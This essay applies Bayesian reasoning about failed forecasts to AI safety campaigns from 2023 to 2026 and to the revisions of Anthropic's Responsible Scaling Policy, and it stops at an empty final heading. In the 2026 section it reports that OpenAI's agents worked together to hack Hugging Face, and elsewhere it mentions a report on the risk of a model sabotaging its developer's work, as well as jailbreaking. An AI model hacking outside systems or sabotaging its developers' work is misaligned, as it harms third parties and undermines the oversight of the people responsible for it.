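Someone who blames an outside shock is claiming that the result would have been bad even if the theory were correct. If so, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 and the failure is weaker evidence against the theory. Someone who claims to be early is saying that the result isn't in yet. The forecaster who made "the right mistake" may have been right to warn of a flood, but should still become less confident in the method that predicted it.

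Any of these defences can be true, so a single use proves little. An expert's response to a success is more revealing. A pollster who correctly predicts the winner of a race decided by 200 votes could just as fairly say she was almost wrong.

Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their beliefs with how much they should have, given the odds they had stated beforehand. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, foxes who were surprised by a result made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs only 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and people who think their forecast was right have no reason to revise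 their beliefs.

### How a modest misreading reverses a decision

In the earlier campaign example, a bad result had a 20% chance if the campaign was sound and an 80% chance if it was unsound, so it should lower a group's confidence that the campaign is sound from 50% to 20%. With 10 to gain and 6 to lose, the group breaks even at 37.5% confidence (0.375 × 10 = 0.625 × 6) and should stop below that.

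Suppose the director argues that an election distracted lawmakers during the pilot, so even a sound campaign would have had a 53% chance of a bad result. She still accepts the 80% figure for an unsound one. Her likelihood ratio is 53:80, or about 1:1.5.

| | Accurate reading | Charitable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1:4 | 1:1.5 |
| Confidence after the bad result | 20% | 40% |
| Estimated value of continuing | −2.8 | +0.4 |
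| Decision | Stop | Continue |

The director admits the result was bad and has become less confident, so she probably feels she has learned from it. But she makes the same decision as someone who ignored the trial, at an expected loss of 2.8. Any reading of the result milder than about 1:1.67 would lead her to the same decision.

An accurate reader's confidence drops by 30 percentage points, and the group will stop the campaign only if its own confidence drops by at least 12.5 points, or about 42% as much. If it moved 59% of the way, like Tetlock's foxes, it would end up about 32% confident and stop. If it moved 19% of the way, like the hedgehogs, it would still be about 44% confident and continue. This comparison is rough because Tetlock's experts were forecasting world events, and people judging their own campaign may well do worse.

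A second failure would usually correct the mistake. If the director read it just as charitably, her confidence would fall from 40% to about 31%, and she would stop one trial late. Discounting bad results does much more damage if she accepts good ones at full strength. Suppose the first trial succeeds, raising her confidence to 80%, and every later trial fails. An accurate reader would stop after the second failure, but the director would stop only after the fifth.

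### When two people should draw opposite conclusions

The director's reading was wrong because the example stipulated the true ratio. In practice people have to estimate it, and careful people can disagree. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. It is reasonable for Alice to become more confident that Smith is the stronger player, because she believes Smith is playing white, and for Bob to become more confident in Jones, because he believes Jones is playing white.

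Jern and colleagues found that a result can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if it also depends on something other than the hypothesis, such as who is playing white, and they disagree about that. If they agree on how likely each result is under each hypothesis, they share a likelihood ratio, so their beliefs must move in the same direction, however differently they started.

The death penalty experiment could fit this description. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth when most experts already believe it, but only a 50% chance when most experts are wrong, because of their bias. Two studies will then conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% if they are wrong, so a conflict is evidence that they are wrong. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. After reading two conflicting studies,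 she should be about 88% sure that it deters murder. Bob is equally sure of the opposite view and equally sure that most experts disagree with him, so his confidence should rise by the same amount.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results don't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the students used it. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) also argues that people can polarize even when they evaluate evidence without bias. Even the one-sided quality ratings could be partly reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it, just as most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 40°C in a snowstorm.

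In a study by Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a breakdown that ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more certain that it was not. A supporter may expect breakdowns even at a safe plant and be reassured that this one did no harm, while an opponent may think a safe plant wouldn't have broken down at all. A near miss with AI might lead to similar arguments.

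### Telling an honest disagreement from a motivated one

Alice and Bob can settle their argument about the chess game by asking who is playing white. Colleagues who disagree about a pilot can likewise try to name the background belief that divides them, then check it. If the director blames the election, she could find out whether lawmakers who weren't up for election were any more willing to sign. If the check goes against her explanation, someone reading the result honestly should drop it, but someone who mainly wants to continue will probably find another. Researchers can do something similar by fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data. *Rational Irrationality*, a paper on beliefs about climate change, reports that this can help identify what causes people to polarize.

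The director's excuse would also be more believable if she had written it down before the pilot. If she thought in advance that an election would make the results unreliable, she should have been ready to discount a good result as well.

Dorst offers a further test in *Rational Polarization*, pointing out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must match their estimate of their future rational opinion. They can expect evidence to move them, but can't predict which way it will move them on average. In the campaign example, good and bad results are equally likely and take an accurate reader from 50% to either 80% or 20%, which still averages 50%. The charitable director goes to 80% or 40%, an average of 60%, so she could have predicted before the pilot began that it would, on average, make her 10 points more confident.

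Alice's response to the death penalty studies passes this test. Conflicting studies made her more confident, but if both had found no deterrent effect, her confidence would have dropped from 80% to about 54%. Dorst thinks people do polarize predictably and that this can be rational, but his view requires him to reject the standard assumptions.

A funder that reviews dozens of programmes could apply the test by recording its confidence in each before and after the review. If its confidence nearly always rises, and the programmes' later performance doesn't justify the increase, the funder is probably interpreting its results too favourably. A group with a single campaign can't learn much this way, because its confidence should rise if the campaign is sound.

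## What did AI safety campaigners conclude from the campaigns of 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, people worried about advanced AI tried a public letter, state legislation and international diplomacy, and the board of one laboratory dismissed its chief executive. The results were mixed, and campaigners still disagree about what to learn from them. Few had said beforehand what result would change their minds.

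### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, organized the letter, and thousands signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No laboratory paused, and Musk started his own, xAI, the same year.

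Six months after the letter, Tegmark said it had made more impact than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a planned summit in Britain. He also said he hadn't expected companies to stop. That may well be true, but he said it after they had carried on. The hearings are weak evidence of the letter's influence. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 about a week before, so senators would probably have wanted to question AI companies anyway.

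Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, and by his standard even full compliance with a six-month pause would have achieved very little.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

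The board's firing of Altman tested a safety measure that many campaigners had valued, though it wasn't a campaign. According to Africanews, OpenAI's founders set up the company so that researchers, not investors, would have the final say over how it used its technology. Altman had said that June that it was important for the board to be able to fire him. When the board did fire him, it was unable to make the decision last.

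Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, stood by the dismissal in 2024. They concluded that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, so governments have to regulate them. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, instead blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought the directors had put the benefits of AI at risk.

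The dispute may not have been about safety. Africanews describes an "in-house coup" led by safety-focused colleagues, but according to OpenAI's summary, a law firm it hired to review the episode found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. If so, the episode is good evidence that staff and investors can overpower a board, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a board that gave a clear safety reason.

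### Two California bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

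A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers liable for catastrophic harm in the way SB 1047 would have.

Wiener called the veto of SB 1047 a setback but said the debate had greatly advanced the cause of AI safety internationally. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill, had warned that it would harm open-source development and academic research, but the veto meant that nobody could find out whether she was right. She then helped lead the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, so that bill may owe as much to SB 1047's critics as to its supporters.

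The advocacy group Encode describes Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, as a central figure behind SB 53. In 2026 Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates, campaigned against Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, and Bores lost. Calvin saw the loss as encouraging. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the fund got involved, and that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin may be right, but a win would also have counted as a sign that voters resent AI money, so the defeat can't have been much of a test of that idea. The vote also wasn't much of a choice for or against regulation, since Bores's rival Lasher had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill.

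### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

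France named the third meeting, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the first summit, at Bletchley, called its declaration a landmark achievement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Both could be right, since they were judging different meetings. The series as a whole is harder to judge, because the five objectives Britain published before Bletchley included goals such as a shared understanding of the risks, which almost any signed declaration would satisfy.

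### Habryka and Karnofsky

Campaigners argued over much of this record in February 2026, after Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under earlier versions, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic mainly justified the change by arguing that the risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

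Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works for Anthropic, posted a personal account of why he favoured the change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the whole strategy behind the old policy had failed.

That strategy relied on if-then commitments, which are promises that if an AI model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will be delayed. Supporters had high hopes for the strategy in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that adopting such a policy would ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice when further progress became too dangerous, and react. Karnofsky wrote at the time that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to pause under certain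 conditions, and that this agreement would make good regulation easier to win. He gave no date or probability.

Habryka says he and others argued in 2023 for telling policymakers that progress was already too fast, but that most of the field's resources went to conditional commitments, partly through organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which were supposed to develop the tests. He thinks this was a huge waste. He says no company or country had really signed up, the few that did something similar had regretted it, and there were no clear tests to show when a model had become too dangerous. He saw more political interest in what he calls direct regulation, such as liability for harm, licensing or a moratorium on new data centres, and urged people to advocate that instead.

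Karnofsky agreed that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for these policies now looked untenable. But he had seen almost no interest in slowing AI immediately, so he thought the record counted even more heavily against "pause now" movements. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one, because researchers would have lost the chance to learn from more advanced models while the risk of catastrophe hardly fell.

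They agreed about most of the events and disagreed about which strategy should get the credit or blame.

| Part of the record | Habryka | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody paused | A sudden pause in 2023 was never feasible, so this isn't the right measure | Counts more against calls to pause now than against conditional commitments |
| New laws | The EU's AI Act is closer to direct regulation, because its duties don't wait for a model to reach a threshold | SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice have significant elements that resemble RSPs |
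| Company behaviour | Companies that tried something like if-then commitments regretted it | Testing models and adding safeguards to match has changed what companies do |

Habryka and Karnofsky disagree partly about how to describe the same events. Habryka considers SB 1047 the closest that campaigners came to success, because its liability rules didn't depend on testing what a model could do. But the bill also required written safety plans, so Karnofsky could count it as partly a success for his own approach. The companies at Seoul signed something with an if-then form, which seems to contradict Habryka's claim that none had. Habryka could answer that a promise isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

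Karnofsky also objected that Habryka was comparing a broad category with a narrow one. Direct regulation covers almost any rule that would slow AI, while getting companies to adopt RSPs and legislators to copy them is a single programme. He suggested comparing specific goals, such as a deliberate slowdown and RSP-based rules, and then comparing the two broader approaches. He thought the conditional side came out ahead in both comparisons.

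The exchange did change some opinions. Habryka first said that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had been oriented around its RSP. After Karnofsky objected, Habryka lowered his estimate of the policy's share of the company's work to 15–20%. Another participant wrote that Habryka's view of these policies had held up better than their own and promised to explain their mistakes, but still disagreed with many of his conclusions.

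It was harder to establish what people had believed in 2023. Someone from METR said that its strategy had been fairly constant, but added that their memory wasn't great and they might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. In a separate discussion, Yudkowsky asked people to note that he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty. A reader looked for a published prediction and couldn't find one. Someone else remembered him saying it at an event in 2024, to a room of more than 30 people. Only the people in that room can give him credit for it without relying on someone else's memory.

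### What each of them would need to show

Habryka's argument depends on how much effort each strategy received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conditional work produced 6 units of useful policy and direct advocacy produced 1. Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money moved to the conditional plan. If that is right and direct advocacy got 5%, conditional work produced 0.1 units per percentage point of the field's resources and direct advocacy produced 0.2. But if the conditional plan got only 20%, it produced 0.3 units per point, more than direct advocacy.

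Other participants thought 60% was too high. One pointed to all the technical work on making models safer, and Karnofsky doubted that most people in AI safety had worked on either testing or if-then commitments. He added that people were enthusiastic about testing models before the idea of if-then commitments came along, and that testing has benefits that don't depend on that idea. So part of the effort that Habryka counts as wasted may have been worthwhile.

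Habryka would also need to show that direct proposals make progress when people seriously try them. ControlAI's 125 British signatories show at most that some lawmakers will listen to a blunt warning about extinction. It would help if he and Karnofsky agreed on how to classify bills before counting them, so that neither could later claim the EU's rules as evidence for his side.

Karnofsky needs evidence that companies wouldn't have added the same safeguards without the policies, since they may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. He also needs to show that legislators borrowed from company practice, which is plausible because SB 53 requires frameworks that several companies had already published.

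Finally, he would need to show that calls for a pause had been given a fair chance. A participant who had campaigned for a treaty complained that projects to raise public awareness still had no significant funding. If that is right, the failure of those projects is weak evidence about the strategy. The same participant saw no interest in either a conditional treaty or an unconditional pause, which supports neither man's position.

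Each of them was defending advice he had given in 2023. Karnofsky also works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an unusually large stake in the company's success. Still, he admitted that one of his important hopes had failed. Habryka said that political support was about what he had expected, or slightly higher. That may be true, but it is much easier to say in 2026 than it would have been to predict in 2023.

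### The summer and autumn of 2026

When they had this argument, the movement for an immediate slowdown was still small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But politicians were becoming more interested. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders brought together American and Chinese researchers to call for international cooperation, and the White House was considering an executive order on oversight of advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

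In July, news broke that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By early August, an open letter had called for control over the pace of AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits his claims with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown.

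Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, but by mid-2025 he was playing down the danger. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reports that in September 2026 he said it might be time to slow down.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

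Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came with questions.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire outside assessors and have a committee of directors oversee it all. Four days later more than 60 online creators launched the Team Human campaign. Supporters sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the Center for AI Safety will deliver the statement to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

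### Whose predictions does this help?

These events most strongly support Habryka's earlier argument that lawmakers would be more interested in direct regulation than in conditional rules. After a Senate hearing on rogue AI, one observer quoted by Mowshowitz reported that every senator there seemed to want much tougher liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the observer was delighted by the hearing and only a small part of Congress took part.

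Karnofsky wrote in February that if Anthropic paused alone and tried to raise the alarm, it would look deluded and over-alarmist. By September, several rival executives agreed with Amodei that AI should slow down. This weakens Karnofsky's claim that the record counts especially heavily against calls to pause, since much of that record came from a period when few voters or politicians were paying attention. It doesn't refute him, because Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down rather than stopping alone, and Karnofsky had said that the political environment could change.

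The hearing also supports the case for the organizations that Habryka had criticized. The heads of METR and Apollo were among the witnesses. In the February exchange, the person from METR had said that METR might one day help turn greater political will into a better-informed response. That prediction was vague, but the hearing matched it fairly well.

The White House accord is weaker evidence than it looks. Its monitoring and outside assessment resemble the broader programme Karnofsky favours, but its four commitments set no capability at which a company must delay a model. They therefore aren't if-then commitments, and they don't require anyone to slow down. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says they "do not appear to go much further" than what leading companies had already promised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord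 creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump said AI firms should police themselves. A president with that view would probably choose a voluntary agreement whichever strategy campaigners had followed.

According to the newsletter, the most important part of the accord may be the companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Amodei had said that companies would need a government waiver to discuss slowing down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the accord works as that waiver, a voluntary agreement could lead to the slowdown that direct campaigners want, and both camps could reasonably claim credit for it.

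More attention is not necessarily good either. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. If he is right, a campaign could get every meeting and signature it wants and still make AI more dangerous, so neither Habryka nor Karnofsky can answer him by counting supporters.

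### Why it is hard to say what caused the change

In Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggested that the Hugging Face attack changed the companies' minds, because they had thought they had their systems under control. TPR gives more weight to Coxon's resignation. Mowshowitz thinks the attack accelerated a change that was already under way, and that the resignation was the tipping point. He also says that Soares and Yudkowsky's book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar, which prepared him to react to both events.

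They could all be partly right. The numbers in the table are invented and represent how many lawmakers out of 100 would support a slowdown.

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier campaigning | 0 | 2 |
| Earlier campaigning | 1 | 10 |

With both the campaigning and the incident, ten lawmakers support a slowdown. Without the campaigning only two would, so a campaigner can truthfully say that her work accounts for eight of the ten. A sceptic can just as truthfully credit the incident with nine, since only one lawmaker would support a slowdown without it. The two claims add up to 17 because most of the support depended on both causes. Before the incident in July, though, the campaigner would have had one supporter to show for her work, and a funder could reasonably have concluded that it was failing.

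A campaign with poor results may not be laying the groundwork for anything. Even if campaigning had no effect, the same incident would still have produced some supporters, and campaigners would have been tempted to take credit for them. The claim to have laid groundwork is a version of the "right but early" defence that Tetlock heard from political experts, and it is convincing only from people who said beforehand that they were preparing for a shock.

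Campaigners could look for better evidence by comparing lawmakers they had briefed before July with similar ones they hadn't. If the briefed lawmakers changed their positions much more after the attack, the briefings probably mattered. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be more worried than their colleagues, so a fairer comparison would be with those who had accepted a briefing but not yet received it when the news broke.

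## What happened when AI laboratories tied themselves to public safety rules?

Habryka and Karnofsky debated the RSP as a strategy for the whole field, but it began as a rule that Anthropic wrote for itself. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, no other AI company had issued anything like it, so nobody knew how it would work in practice. Two and a half years later, Anthropic removed the part that might have forced it to stop building models. The company says it made the change because of what it had learned from experience, but many critics think it did so because keeping its word would have been expensive.

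### A promise with a footnote

The policy grouped the safeguards in its if-then commitments into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, applied to models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, planning to define them once it knew more.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that the rule would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help convince companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to build alone.

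The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2, issued in October 2024, made the clause much wider, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

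The original clause would almost never have applied, but the wider one could apply in any close race with a less careful competitor, the situation Anthropic most expected to face. The earlier example of a laboratory's promise showed that an escape clause works best when using it has a downside for the company. METR's 2023 proposal included such a downside by expecting a company that invoked the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

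Version 2 also drew on a review of the first year. Anthropic admits in its log of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also stopped specifying tests in advance and asked staff to argue in writing that a model was still far from the threshold.

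These changes could plausibly reflect learning, and the same version added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research. But a written case leaves more room for judgement, and so for motivated reasoning, than a test with a pass mark.

### The first threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly aim to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it had no proof that the models were dangerous. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

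Anthropic's models are in what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can't argue that they are harmless, but passing a quick test doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. Laboratory trials with real participants are more informative, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

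Anthropic treated this evidence as a reason to act, though staff who wanted to avoid new safeguards could easily have read it as a reason to wait. That choice is the best evidence that the rule worked. The safeguards were also fairly easy to adopt, since the company says it could add them without an unreasonable burden on its operations.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions) than by stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply. Karnofsky has since said that protecting models from skilled employees with authorized access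 would have been unrealistic in the time available, which suggests that feasibility also mattered.

The threshold for AI research was harder to judge. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not done so, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold.

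### What version 3.0 changed

| | Before 24 February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | Delay in certain competitive situations, and otherwise decide case by case |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Higher ASLs, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
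| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on overall risk every three to six months |

In the Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover models that it uses only internally, if those pose significant extra risk. Outsiders must review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

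Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes two situations in which the company will delay a highly capable model. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival. The wider clause of version 2 would also have released Anthropic from its commitment in that case, so the legal difference between the versions is smaller than the headlines suggested. But Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception under version 2, which it no longer has to do.

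Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. One made explicit that Anthropic can still pause in other situations. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the company's board, request outside review of a Risk Report. The July version required the company to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, but it also required the company to disclose when it has redacted the public version.

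Anthropic has had to clarify its new threshold for automated research repeatedly. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Both times it chose the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect that.

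The choice of definition could soon matter. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. This speedup resembles the threshold, though faster development doesn't necessarily mean that capabilities are improving twice as fast. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met.

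### Karnofsky's case against the old rule

Karnofsky led the rewrite and takes significant responsibility for it. He says he always saw the original as a first draft and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had real successes, most clearly in protecting against jailbreaking. Researchers prioritized new classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy required them. People across the company who had other priorities then had to fit the classifiers into the product, handle complaints when they blocked harmless questions, and decide which customers to exempt. These people cooperated because the goal was public and an officer was responsible for it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort, but he doubts it would have happened otherwise.

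The effect on security was more mixed. Staff put a lot of work into limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, to prevent anyone from copying out a whole model. Karnofsky considers this a decent bet, but worries that it distracted from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky's main complaint is about the higher levels. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The safeguards would then have had to withstand attacks backed by foreign states, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. He compares the problem to running, where aiming for a personal best makes someone faster than aiming for a world record.

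Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could have done the company great damage, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

A severe safety rule can produce less caution than a mild one. Suppose that declaring a model dangerous prevents 10 units of harm if it really is dangerous, and none if it isn't. If a declaration triggers safeguards with a burden of 2 units, it is worth making whenever the chance of danger is above 20%. If it triggers a pause with a burden of 8 units, it is worth making only above 80%. A model with a 50% chance of being dangerous would get extra safeguards under the mild rule and no response under the severe one. Honest reviewers can produce this result by demanding more evidence for findings with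 heavier consequences.

This supports Karnofsky's diagnosis more than his remedy. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by giving the decision to people who wouldn't be hurt by a pause. Karnofsky replies that outside review is promising but experimental. Few candidates have both the expertise and the independence, partly because Anthropic's employees are possible donors to the non-profits that might do the work. The company has therefore tested external review but made it compulsory only at a very high level of capability.

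Some people asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old rule and use the escape clause later. Karnofsky thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. With the evidence still unclear, he thought other developers would learn only that a company can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

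Habryka says he asked Anthropic employees about an earlier understanding that the company wouldn't push forward the state of AI. Many disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise. They told him that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. On more than a dozen occasions, he says, employees told him the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. If his account is right, staff answered a complaint about a vaguer promise by pointing to a firm policy, which later turned out not to be firm either.

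The written record partly supports him. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Another critic wrote that everyone expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned, but few expected it to abandon the if-then structure altogether. The critic added that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work.

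Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. He also pointed out that his own articles had mentioned escape clauses from the start. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, and said his complaint was about what other employees had told him.

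A more basic objection is that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at will. Karnofsky answers that the policy was not easy to rewrite, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. That is true of the process inside the company, but outsiders who relied on the promise had no say in the change.

One critic also pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic listed its shares. By the afternoon of the first day of trading that November, her fortune had risen from just over $14 billion to $22.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times. The founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, though nothing obliges them to. This doesn't show why they changed the policy, but the people considering a pause had a great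 deal of money to lose from one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the policy was weak from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already cause. She said the change dropped a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used to market itself.

Another commenter complained about tone, arguing that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up protections the world needs, it should be shouting for help and telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky did write that society can't leave safety up to the companies, but a reader wished he hadn't confined the point to a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a very long post.

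### GovAI's mixed verdict

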